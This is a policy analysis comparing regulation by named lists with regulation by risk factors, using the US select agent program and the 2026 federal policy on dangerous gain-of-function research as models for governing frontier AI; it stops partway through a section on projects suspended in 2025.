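# Regulating AI Development by Risk Factors Instead of Lists of Systems

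## What lists and risk factors are, and where the question comes from

List-based regulation attaches legal duties to items that a regulator has named in advance, such as a pathogen, a use of artificial intelligence (AI) or a particular AI model. Risk-factor-based regulation attaches duties to anything that has, or is expected by experts to have, certain dangerous properties, whatever its name. Governments have tried both approaches for research with dangerous pathogens. Anyone drafting law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now faces the same choice. The choice matters most for things that do not exist yet, because a regulator cannot name a virus that nobody has made or a model that nobody has trained, but may be able to describe what would make one dangerous.

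The two designs differ in their trigger, the test that decides whether a rule applies to a given thing or activity. The main list in US biosecurity covers select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that people must register with the government to possess, use or transfer. It had more than 80 entries when Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied it in *Catching bugs* (2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The trigger is whether a pathogen or toxin is named on the list. A laboratory must therefore register even if it only stores anthrax bacteria in a freezer, but it need not register to try to make a common cold virus deadlier, because cold viruses are not listed.

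The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Work with any biological agent counts as DGOF research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. The cold-virus project would meet this definition if the resulting virus could, for example, fill hospitals beyond their capacity. The untouched anthrax would not meet it, but still requires registration because the policy leaves the select agent rules in force.

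The seven outcomes are also a list, but a list of properties that any agent might acquire. The 2024 policy that this one replaced already named much the same outcomes, but its first category also required a listed agent, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*. For that category, the 2026 policy changed the trigger mainly by removing the list of agents.

In AI, suppose a regulator worries about models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It could publish a list of models known to give such help and require their developers to guard them. A newer model with the same ability would then stay outside the rule until somebody added it to the list. Or the regulator could write a rule that covers any model with that ability, and leave each developer to find out whether its model has it. That usually takes a capability evaluation, which tests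 whether a model can do something, usually something dangerous.

Such tests are laborious, and nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. So lawmakers often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. The usual one is a compute threshold, a number of training operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs) above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Like a risk factor, a threshold covers models that nobody has named, but a large training run is not in itself dangerous. A threshold also allows a prospective rule, one that applies to a thing because of what it is expected to do, before it has done it or even exists. The DGOF definition is also prospective, since it covers work with "a substantial risk" of a bad outcome and not only work that has produced one.

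### Coverage and duties are separate choices

Regulators must also decide what a rule requires of the people it covers. They can require the same fixed set of safety measures from everyone, or they can assess each case and set measures to fit. Writers on both pathogens and AI often conflate this choice with the choice of trigger, although either trigger can be combined with either kind of requirement. US biosecurity has examples of all four combinations.

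| | Fixed checklist of measures | Measures set case by case |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage by list** | Select agent rules: named pathogens and toxins, with standard requirements for each tier of the list | Restricted experiments under the select agent rules: named kinds of experiment, each needing its own approval and conditions |
| **Coverage by risk factors** | Biosafety levels: an agent's infectivity, transmissibility and severity point to one of four levels, each with set practices | 2026 policy on high-risk research: any agent that might reach one of seven outcomes, with a review of each project and its own risk plan |

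The restricted experiments include any that combine the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 in a way the rules specify. An investigator may conduct a restricted experiment only with government approval and under the conditions of that approval. The biosafety levels come from a laboratory handbook that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984. The handbook is guidance, but the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) notes that the select agent rules and some contracts in effect give it the force of law.

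Two triggers can lead to very different treatment of the same organism. Anthrax, for example, is among the gravest security threats on the select agent list, yet the handbook calls for only its middle levels of containment. This is because the levels are based on the danger of a laboratory accident, while the list is based on the danger of use as a weapon. A regulator that wants to use risk factors therefore has to specify which risk it means.

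The phrase "risk-based" obscures these differences because it can describe the trigger, the duties, or merely the order in which inspectors visit laboratories. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report several official recommendations that the select agent program become more "risk-based", but these called for different changes. In 2015, a federal committee wanted the CDC to look into a risk-based approach to coverage, because the list missed pathogens that somebody might modify to be more dangerous. An internal CDC review the same year and an outside review in 2017 mostly recommended that inspectors carry out more risk assessments at laboratories already under the rules. *Catching bugs* itself draws the distinction carefully in places, but it also calls the list of pathogens a "checklist".

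In Europe the phrase has another sense. Commentators and officials call the European Union's AI Act risk-based, and the handbook chapter *The European Union's AI Act* ties the label to the Act's sorting of AI systems into four risk categories, from minimal to unacceptable. In the terms used here, the Act is list-based regulation with tiers, because a system counts as high-risk largely by appearing in annexes that list products and uses, such as software for screening job applicants. Lawmakers judged the risk when they wrote the annexes, and a company then checks whether its product is listed.

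The same Act treats general-purpose models differently. According to the European Commission's official page for *Article 51*, a model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged with technical tools and methods. This test is a risk factor, so the Act uses both designs.

### What a list of AI systems could name

A select agent list names organisms. It is less obvious what the entries on an AI list would be.

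The closest parallel in AI would be a list of named models. But developers release new versions every few months, and anyone can make an altered copy of a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. It is unclear how much alteration would turn a listed model into an unlisted one. The National Research Council found a similar problem with the select agent list, where the boundaries around the names were unclear, and asked how similar two genetic sequences must be to share a name.

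Lists of named uses, such as those in the European annexes, avoid that difficulty because a use like hiring stays the same whichever model does the screening. They fit general-purpose models poorly because such models have no single use. They also take effect late. Anderson-Samways and Acharya stress that part of the concern about frontier AI is that some risks may arise during training, before anyone uses the model.

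A list could also name techniques. British law does this for pathogens. Its rules on contained use apply to genetic modification, and a risk assessment then sets the level of containment. *Catching bugs* infers that the rules don't cover an experimenter who makes a virus more dangerous by passing it repeatedly through animals, without genetic engineering. A list of AI training methods would presumably have the same gap, because a developer could create the same danger with an unlisted method.

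### How the question reached AI

Lists of pathogens began as advice in 1974, when the CDC issued lists of microorganisms by hazard to reduce infections among laboratory workers. In the 1990s, the select agent rules gave lists of named pathogens legal force. By the mid-2000s, the technology for making DNA to order had cast doubt on regulating by list.

In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US federal advisory body, described three problems with regulating pathogens by list. DNA synthesis was making it possible to build a pathogen without obtaining a sample. Natural variation and deliberate modification were making it harder to tell which organisms a listed name covered. And synthetic biology might one day produce pathogens unrelated to any known one. The board therefore proposed that experts examine whether a framework based on "predicted features and properties encoded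 by nucleic acids", such as virulence, could be used "in lieu of the current finite list". Under such a framework, a regulator would judge an organism's danger from its genes instead of checking whether it was on a list.

The NIH put the question to the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies. In 2010 the council's committee answered that such prediction was not feasible and would not be for a long time, though computers could already sort new sequences into known groups. The list stayed in use, and the 2015 committee's request shows that the objection to it persisted.

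IAPS applied the question to AI in December 2023. Anderson-Samways and Acharya described the 2006 proposal as prospective and "based on risk factors, rather than a list-based system". In their summary, if we predict that virus X will show risk factor Y, we regulate it. They thought this was fairly close to what many people had in mind for AI, where the worry is also about abilities that have not appeared yet. They themselves recommended a mixture of fixed standards and risk assessment.

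Scientists had therefore already reached a negative verdict on the idea before it was applied to AI, but their verdict concerned predicting danger from a genome sequence alone. The US Government has since adopted "a risk-based approach" for the research it funds. This approach relies on what scientists with relevant expertise would expect an experiment to do, and does not claim to predict danger from genes.

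### Rules, standards and what each costs

Lawyers have long faced a version of the same choice, between rules and standards. A rule's content is fixed in advance, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, while a standard gets its content when somebody applies it, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of hazardous substances in the water supply. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release, while a standard might forbid releases of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

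The economic argument comes from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to settle their content in advance. Standards take more work to apply, both for people working out what they may do and for the officials who judge their conduct. Because the work of creating either is done once and the work of applying it recurs with every case, rules are more efficient where cases are frequent and alike.

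Suppose a list takes 1,000 hours of expert work to draw up and one hour to apply to each case, while a general criterion takes 100 hours to write and ten hours to apply to each case. After *n* cases, the list has taken 1,000 + *n* hours and the criterion 100 + 10*n*. The totals are equal at 100 cases, and after that the list takes less time. But this assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. If every case needs a new entry, the drafting work recurs too, and the list may never save time.

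The select agent program seems to follow this logic, whether or not by design. About 300 institutions were registered in 2016, many of them doing similar work with the same organisms, and they work from checklists. Between 2014 and 2021, only 20 requests met the definition of a restricted experiment, and officials considered each one individually.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how regulating without a list can make prosecution harder. The treaty forbids holding biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, without naming specific agents. Its drafters therefore did not have to compile a list, and the treaty does not go out of date. But the National Research Council points out that to convict someone under the American law that implements the treaty, prosecutors would have to prove that the person had no peaceful intentions.

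Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A researcher can check a list of agents in a minute, but competent people may disagree, even after a week's work, about whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", in the words of the 2026 policy.

The distinction between lists and risk factors is not the same as the one between rules and standards. Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree, so a law that gives a partial list, or states the criteria an official will use, lies somewhere between the two. A compute threshold describes a property instead of naming models, but it is as rule-like as a speed limit. The DGOF definition, which states seven outcomes, is less open than a bare ban on "dangerous research" and much more open than the select agent list.

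Timing also affects the comparison between rules and standards. In Kaplow's analysis, courts decide what a standard requires after someone has acted, whereas pathogen research and most proposals for frontier AI involve permission beforehand. He notes that careful case-by-case judgment is worth more in licensing, because the decision directly controls what happens next, and that people's advance understanding of the law may matter less. This supports the use of risk factors, but only once a project reaches a reviewer. Under the 2026 policy, the researcher first decides whether the definition might apply and attests to the answer in writing.

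## How a list works: the US Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program maintains the select agent list and enforces its rules. In 1995 a microbiologist misrepresented his reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. According to the program's *About Us* page, Congress was concerned that people could so easily obtain such agents legally. In 1996 it ordered the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to draw up a list and regulate transfers. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress passed two more laws, which barred certain people from access and tightened oversight of possession and use. The program has had its present form since 2003. The CDC oversees agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees those that threaten animals or plants, and they share oversight of agents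 that threaten both people and animals.

### How an agent gets on the list

According to *Pathogen Security*, the experts who compiled the first list in 1997 chose forty-odd agents from an export-control list kept by the Australia Group, an association of governments. They considered whether anyone had made a weapon of each agent, how small a dose could infect a person, how contagious it was and whether treatments existed.

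The 2002 law made it compulsory for HHS to weigh an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, the available drugs and vaccines, and anything else the Secretary considers appropriate. When the CDC published its latest changes in the Federal Register, in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), it included a more detailed list of factors, such as the share of patients who die, stability in air, ease of production and the difficulty of cleaning up after a release.

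USDA uses similar criteria, plus one that Congress added in 2018. According to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), USDA must consider whether listing an agent would seriously harm research on the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. Congress did not mention research in its criteria for human pathogens.

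Officials weigh these criteria without a formula, after a committee of government experts gives advice and the departments publish a proposal and take comments. In 2024, nine of the ten commenters on Nipah virus opposed moving it into Tier 1, the part of the list with the strictest rules. The CDC moved it anyway, citing a fatality rate of 40 to 100 percent, a low infectious dose and spread between people. It declined to list four hantaviruses because they spread little from person to person and are hard to grow in a laboratory.

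The creation of Tier 1 shows most clearly how experts turn risk factors into a list. In 2010 President Obama set up a panel to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. The panel scored all 82 agents then on the list against 20 criteria, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Federal Panel Selects Tier 1 Agents*. It looked for the potential to cause mass casualties or economic devastation, communicability, a low infectious dose, and past or current interest in the agent as a weapon, and it put 11 agents in the top tier. It also proposed removing some agents from the list, for reasons such as low potential to kill or the difficulty of producing enough for a serious attack. The tier that officials created in 2012 had 13 entries because they split the panel's botulinum entry in two and added rinderpest, a cattle disease.

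The select agent list is therefore based on risk factors. Experts assess these factors once, beforehand, and the law then attaches duties to the listed agents. A laboratory manager doesn't need to judge how stable plague bacteria are in air to know whether a freezer of them requires registration.

A few entries still leave some assessment to the laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* covers Newcastle disease virus only if it is virulent. A laboratory can establish this by a score of 0.7 or more on a standard test in day-old chicks or by a feature of one of the virus's proteins. The list covers toxins only above set amounts. In 2024 the CDC doubled the exempt amount of conotoxins, which are poisons from cone snails, after government modeling of attacks suggested that the old limit was stricter than the limits for comparable toxins.

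Researchers have also tried to make the choice of toxins more systematic. *The development and use of decision support framework* describes a decision tree whose results for 30 toxins matched the existing list. This suggests that the earlier choices were consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they were correct, since a tree built to select toxins for this program would probably use much the same criteria.

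### What possession requires

A university that wants to work with a listed agent applies to the program, naming the agent, the people who will have access, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors then visit, and the university may acquire the agent only after it receives a certificate of registration.

The FBI must run a security check on everyone who will have access. The university requests access for each person, who fills in a form and provides fingerprints, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The FBI then searches electronic records for grounds on which the law bars access, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or unlawful presence in the country. Approval lasts three years. The check isn't designed to detect bad intentions in someone without a disqualifying record.

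The university must also have three written plans, which Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe: a security plan against theft and unauthorized access, a biosafety plan against infection of staff, and a plan for responding to incidents. If it holds Tier 1 agents, as about half of registered institutions do, it must also assess people's suitability before giving them access to those agents, monitor them afterwards, add physical barriers and intrusion detection, and hold yearly briefings on insider threats.

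Registration covers specific work in specific rooms, so many later changes also need approval. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, and more than half of them changed the description of existing work, according to its annual report for 2024. Institutions must also get approval for each transfer of an agent and immediately report any theft, loss or release. They typically renew their registration every three years.

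Besides combinations of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, the program restricts experiments that make a listed agent resistant to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could compromise control of the disease. It also restricts making DNA that codes for the most lethal toxins, which currently means botulinum toxin. The drug resistance provision resembles the outcomes in the 2026 policy, but it applies only to agents already on the list.

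Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories cannot know in advance which agents a patient's sample will contain, so they are exempt from registration if they secure the sample, report it, and destroy it or send it to a registered laboratory. In 2024, the program received 1,484 reports of listed agents identified in samples, including some from registered laboratories.

### Reviewing the list and removing agents

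By law, HHS and USDA must review and republish the list at least every two years, but the latest review took almost five. The CDC first asked for comments in March 2020, the expert committee met seven times that year, and the departments proposed changes in January 2024. The changes took effect on January 16, 2025.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, the departments removed five agents: three species of *Brucella* bacteria, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen. That left 63 entries, 15 of them in Tier 1. Anderson-Samways and Acharya give a figure of more than 80, which seems to describe the list before officials shortened it in 2012.

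The three *Brucella* species on the list infect livestock and sometimes people. Of 335 comments in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of them. HHS agreed because the disease they cause rarely kills people, rarely spreads between them and responds to antibiotics. Institutions under the CDC had registered these species more often than any other agents, so removing them eased the burden on more laboratories than removing a rarely registered agent would have.

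USDA removed African horse sickness virus from the select agent list even though the disease is often fatal to horses and, as one commenter pointed out, the United States had no vaccine available. USDA wrote in the Federal Register that, under the law, likely use in bioterrorism matters as well as how deadly a disease is. Insects have to carry this virus from horse to horse, which makes it difficult to spread deliberately, and vaccines exist abroad.

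Regulators can also keep an agent in a tier for convenience when its risk factors don't justify it. In 2024, the CDC agreed that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin do not meet the standard for Tier 1, because they are unlikely to cause outbreaks themselves. But it kept them in Tier 1 along with the toxin, which does meet the standard. Because the bacteria produce the toxin, regulating the two differently would have required laboratories to separate the steps of an experiment that fell under each set of rules, and inspectors to check that they did.

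During the same review, a commenter urged replacing the "list-based program" with a "tiered, risk-based program". The CDC replied in the Federal Register that it already considers transmissibility and that the statute requires it to maintain a list. It said it might consider more tiers at the next review. So officials can change the entries and the duties attached to them, but only Congress can replace the list.

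### What the program's results can show

Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that the program has probably reduced risk, basing this partly on how often it has stopped work. The newest annual report, for 2024, allows a comparison with the earlier figures.

| | Earlier | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 291 (2015) | 230 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | About 10 in total (2003–2016) | None |
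| Requests that met the definition of a restricted experiment | 20, of which 8 denied (2014–2021) | 2, both approved |
| People barred after an FBI check | 10 to 30 a year (2015–2023) | 18 |
| Transfers approved | 463 (2015) | 231 |

Ten suspensions and revocations since 2003 is a noticeable number for a program that had about 300 registered institutions in 2016. In each case, officials found violations serious enough to stop work. Nobody knows whether an accident or theft would have followed, or how the same laboratories would have behaved without the rules. The absence of suspensions in 2024 is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either careful laboratories or lenient inspectors.

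The eight denied experiments are more direct evidence, since scientists had asked to do that specific work, but nobody can say how many would have led to harm. Between 2014 and 2021, the program received 113 requests for experiments that might be restricted, and 93 of them did not meet the definition. Researchers used to working with the rules were evidently either unsure where this one applied or too cautious to decide for themselves. A list is much less clear when an entry describes a kind of experiment instead of naming an organism.

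The program also reports that since 2003 there have been no confirmed thefts from registered institutions, no deaths among laboratory workers, and no reported illness in the general public from work with these agents in regulated laboratories. This record is evidence against frequent accidents but tells us little about rare ones. If a serious incident happened at random once every seven years on average, the chance of seeing none in 21 years would still be about 5 percent (*e*⁻³). Two decades without an incident therefore cannot show that the program prevents an event that might happen once in a century.

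In smaller incidents, people are exposed mostly at facilities that are not registered with the program. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, a term that includes needlesticks and animal bites, and no one became ill. Unregistered facilities submitted 190 of these reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up. This can happen when a laboratory handles a patient's sample on an open bench and only later learns what was in it. The list doesn't help at that stage because nobody yet knows which agent the sample contains.

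Some listed agents have also been found in places that never registered them. In September 2026 the CDC proposed a standard form for reporting such discoveries, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*.

### What a list of names leaves out

A list misses organisms that nobody has made yet, and it can take years to add newly discovered ones. In 2010 scientists identified a strain of *Bacillus cereus*, usually a fairly harmless bacterium, that causes a disease like anthrax. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists* that the strain took six years to reach the select agent list, and that many other countries' and organizations' lists still lacked it.

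Officials can list artificial organisms that they anticipate, as they did in November 2021 with viruses that combine parts of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. But Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that the gravest biological risks come from engineered pathogens, and there are far more possible combinations than a committee could name. The rules also cover some DNA, such as a sequence that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that they don't cover other worrying sequences that fall short of a whole genome. Companies that screen DNA orders against lists of known threats can also miss sequences designed with AI.

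A well-known pathogen can also be left off the list. The H2N2 influenza virus caused the 1957 pandemic but was not on the list in 2024, when a commenter asked why. The CDC replied that it would keep assessing the list but gave no reason specific to H2N2. According to Millett and colleagues, a project to make this virus more transmissible would not have required enhanced federal oversight in 2023. The 2026 policy addresses that gap for federally funded work.

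It can also be unclear which organisms a name covers. Listing agents by species relies on the assumption that an organism's place in the family tree indicates what it can do, and Millett and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in both directions. A weakened strain used in a vaccine belongs to the same species as its dangerous ancestor, so scientists have to ask the program to exclude it. A virus assembled from several families may fall outside the list even if it contains genes from a listed agent. For some viruses assembled from members of a single family, the program's guidance calls for "careful review" to decide whether they are select agents.

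Monkeypox virus has a more dangerous form (clade I) and a milder one (clade II), which the rules exclude. In 2024 the CDC considered listing only clade I, but it kept the broader name because common tests did not distinguish the two. A sample of unknown clade therefore counts as a select agent. The CDC did change "Ebola virus" to the genus *Ebolavirus*, in line with the international committee that names viruses. The list now covers any virus that scientists classify in that genus, including any not yet discovered, so part of its scope depends on a scientific naming system.

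Millett and colleagues would keep lists for controlling whole organisms, especially where possession is a crime and the law has to be specific, but they suggest several changes. Regulators could identify each entry by its number in a public database instead of by a name. They could publish the reason for each entry, so that organisms with equivalent effects would be easier to add. They could also set triggers in advance, so that a virus would be added automatically if, for example, it attached strongly enough to human cells and people had no immunity to it. Risk factors would then determine when a list is updated, and laboratories would still have a name to check.

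Researchers may also wrongly assume that an unlisted agent is not dangerous. An agent may be missing from the list because it would make a poor weapon, because a treatment exists, or because no one has reviewed it. African horse sickness virus is as deadly to horses as it was before USDA removed it. The recommended containment for *Brucella* stayed at level 3 of 4 after its removal, and USDA had to explain in the Federal Register that delisting does not affect this level.

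It is unclear how often scientists assume that unlisted work is safe, but one piece of evidence suggests that many do not. In a 2009 survey cited by Millett and colleagues, some life scientists said their own work had potential for misuse. More than two-thirds of them would have fallen outside the later federal policy on such research, which required review only for certain experiments with certain listed agents.

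### The costs to research

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that, shortly before the current rules took effect, the CDC estimated they would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. The CDC expected the rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions. Far fewer are registered today. The estimate may have been too high, institutions may have given up their agents, or both.

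The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed colleagues across the country and documented 13 cases in which laboratories destroyed microbes after the restrictions that followed the 2001 attacks. Old collections can be valuable because scientists use them to understand new strains. But Imperiale cautioned, in KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011), that the survey could not show how common such destruction was and might have missed cases.

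When the government removed the five agents, APHIS, the USDA agency that helps run the program, said that the regulations keep the public safe but also limit research into countermeasures and treatments. Researchers and livestock groups who wanted to develop better *Brucella* vaccines for wildlife had already complained about such limits. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found limited and mixed evidence on whether the rules have weakened the country's defenses against biological attack.

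The number of registered institutions fell by a fifth between 2015 and 2024, and 105 withdrew over that decade. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed to work with listed agents, but that does not show whether the rules had influenced their plans. The decline could count as a drawback of the program or as a benefit, since fewer laboratories with dangerous pathogens means fewer places from which one could escape.

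*Trimming tiers* (2025), a paper by researchers at Georgetown University, argues that the burden on research also keeps the list from shrinking. Listing an agent makes it harder to study, so evidence that might justify its removal arrives slowly. The government has published criteria for adding agents but no clear path for removing them. Tier 1 has changed only twice since 2012, each time by an addition. The paper contrasts this with the endangered species list, where the same published criteria govern listing and removal.

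They propose using the list to direct research. They compared Tier 1 agents with the others on seven criteria, which cover vaccines, treatments, spread between hosts and the death rate without treatment, along with other factors such as past weapons programs. From this they built a profile of a typical agent in each group. They then designed priority experiments and set thresholds that could justify reconsidering an agent's status if met. For instance, an effective new vaccine could lead officials to review whether an agent still belongs in Tier 1.

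This would give scientists a reason to work on the most dangerous agents, but more people would handle them before anyone knew whether the work would succeed. Experiments can change only some of the factors. They can produce a better treatment for plague, one of the agents that the Georgetown researchers think may have stayed on the list too long, but they can't change the fact that states once tried to weaponize it. The 2010 panel considered such history when it chose the Tier 1 agents, so officials would still have to decide how much it should matter once a disease is treatable.

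## How a risk-factor rule works: pathogen research in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

The select agent rules mainly control who may hold a dangerous pathogen. Since 2012, separate federal policies have governed what scientists may do with pathogens in government-funded research. The first policy had two short lists, one of agents and one of effects. Officials later lengthened the list of agents and then dropped it, but the list of effects has hardly changed.

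### From fifteen agents to any agent

The 2012 policy covered "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results somebody could misuse. It listed 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and the deadlier kinds of bird flu, and seven effects, such as making an agent easier to transmit or harder to treat. A project went to review only if it used one of the 15 agents or toxins and was likely to produce one of the seven effects. Reviewers then judged whether somebody could misuse the results to do serious harm.

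The government adopted a rule without a list in 2017, but for a narrower class of research. It had paused some work on MERS, SARS and influenza viruses in 2014 (Reason, 2025). The 2017 framework applied when the health department was considering funding work that might enhance a pathogen until it could spread widely among people and make them severely ill. The 2026 policy is by far the broadest American risk-factor rule for pathogen research, but it is not the first.

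The 2024 policy combined both approaches. Its first category kept the two lists but expanded the list of agents to include all select agents and many other high-risk pathogens. Its second category covered work that might give any pathogen pandemic potential, or enhance a pathogen that already had it. A project is covered only if it meets every condition in its row of the table.

| Policy | Agent | Effect | Harm | What follows |
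|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed agents | One of seven listed effects | Judged later, during review | Review, and a risk plan if there is concern |
| 2024, category 1 | One on a longer list | One of a similar set of effects | Results could be misused | Review by the institution and the funder |
| 2024, category 2 | Any pathogen | New or enhanced pandemic potential | Part of the definition of pandemic potential | Additional review by the funding department |
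| 2026, DGOF research | Any biological agent | One of seven outcomes | Could seriously harm society | No federal funding |

Removing the list of agents widened this rule a great deal, because each condition in a rule narrows it. The US Government defines a biological agent as any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of either, that can harm a human, animal, plant or "other living organism". Read literally, that includes viruses that infect only bacteria. Changing which bacteria such a virus infects would alter its host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. Only the condition about harm to society keeps such work outside the rule. UCLA (2026) tells its researchers that the policy applies to all biological agents used in life sciences research.

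The harm condition therefore determines which projects the rule covers, as the list of agents used to, but each researcher now has to apply it to each project.

The policy also keeps some lists. A footnote places "mirror organisms" under the first outcome, enhancing an agent's harmful consequences. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and some scientists fear that they could threaten all living things. The drafters evidently doubted that the general wording would cover them. The half of the policy on foreign research also bars funding for work involving "entities of concern", which officials are to name in a published list. The policy describes itself as a "shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach", but that describes only how it treats organisms.

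### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a university virologist wants a federal grant to study how a common respiratory virus might escape the immunity a vaccine gives. The findings could help keep the vaccine effective. But one of the seven outcomes is disrupting the effectiveness of an immunization, so the virologist must consider whether the work could produce a virus that does this.

Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the project is DGOF research, "potential DGOF research" or neither, and attest to the answer in writing. Potential DGOF research is work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. The policy requires researchers to consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, among others, but does not explain what an epistemic risk is.

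If the virologist decides that the project is neither, the application goes ahead in the ordinary way, though the funding agency checks that decision and can disagree. If the project might qualify as either, the virologist takes it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The virologist and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, which accompanies the application.

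If the agency is interested in funding the project, it also asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include safeguards, such as cybersecurity and limits on who may enter the laboratory, and changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research will take place. For example, the virologist might propose to study only weakened forms of the virus.

Both documents go to a new independent review body, which serves every federal agency. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for emergencies and national security needs. The funding agency then decides. Previously, agencies largely reviewed their own projects.

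The committee checks a funded project at least once a year. If the virologist sees at any point that the work may meet the definition of DGOF research, the work must stop immediately, and the university and the agency must be told within 24 hours. The definition covers work that seeks, risks or "achieves" certain outcomes, so a project that everyone judged safe can become prohibited because of its results.

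The policy is unclear about what the review can approve. One table lists potential DGOF research as permissible after review, but the definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes plans for performing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, the definition would require the virologist to change the project until it could no longer lead to any of the outcomes, which would leave the national body nothing to permit. A more plausible reading is that the body checks whether the changes have made the risk of DGOF research low enough. Agencies will have to clarify which reading applies.

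### The words that carry the prediction

Which research the policy covers depends largely on how likely an outcome has to be. The policy gives no percentages and expresses likelihood in several ways. DGOF research has "a substantial risk" of achieving an outcome, while potential DGOF research "could potentially" result in one, and the policy defines neither phrase.

The phrase "has the potential" does have a definition. It applies when people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect an outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

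This wording is a reasonable attempt at a rule that is difficult to draft. The test is what experts in the field would generally expect, so researchers can't avoid the rule because they were optimistic about their own work. The wording also excludes remote possibilities, which matters because almost any experiment on a living microbe could conceivably make it more dangerous.

But the defined phrase appears in neither trigger, only in supporting provisions such as the one on which institutions need a review committee. Another provision requires researchers to halt a project that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Anyone applying that sentence has to estimate the chance that a project will turn out to have a chance of producing an outcome.

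Suppose experts put the chance that the virologist's work will produce a vaccine-resistant virus at 2 percent. That is probably not a substantial risk, although some people would say it is for a virus that could cause a pandemic. In ordinary English, the work could "potentially" produce such a virus, but so could work with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. If "could potentially" means the same as "has the potential", the one-in-a-million project is excluded and whether the 2 percent project is covered is a matter of opinion. Agencies could settle much of this by saying that the definition of "has the potential" also applies to the triggers.

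Another difficulty is that the policy considers the probability of a harm and its size separately, while risk analysts usually multiply the two. Imagine one project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of creating a virus that would kill ten million people if it escaped, and another with a 1-in-5 chance of creating one that would kill a thousand. If the two viruses were equally likely to escape, the first project would carry fifty times as many expected deaths. Yet experts might well call its bad outcome "highly unlikely" and exclude it, while the second project would be covered if a thousand deaths counted as significant harm. A sensible reviewer would take a small chance more seriously when the possible harm is greater, but the definition doesn't require reviewers to do so.

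The harm condition is even broader. "Significant negative societal consequences" can affect public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and smaller effects in several sectors can count together. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Harm can also come from an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself, so a project could qualify because publishing its results would be dangerous, even if no microbe escaped the lab.

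According to a footnote to the trigger, some research will help to develop medical countermeasures, and this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. It is unclear whether this weighing is part of the definition of DGOF research or comes afterwards. If it is part of the definition, a sufficiently useful project is not DGOF research. If it comes afterwards, it makes no difference, because the ban on funding DGOF research has no exception for benefits, even for a project like the virologist's, whose whole purpose is a better vaccine.

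### The projects suspended in 2025

Officials had already applied similar wording for more than a year before the policy appeared. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that required a new policy and a pause on DGOF research in the meantime. The order defined this research by the same seven outcomes, but covered only work that would "seek or achieve" them. The 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had been preparing for that date, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced on May 7 that the order superseded the agency's plans to carry out the 2024 policy.

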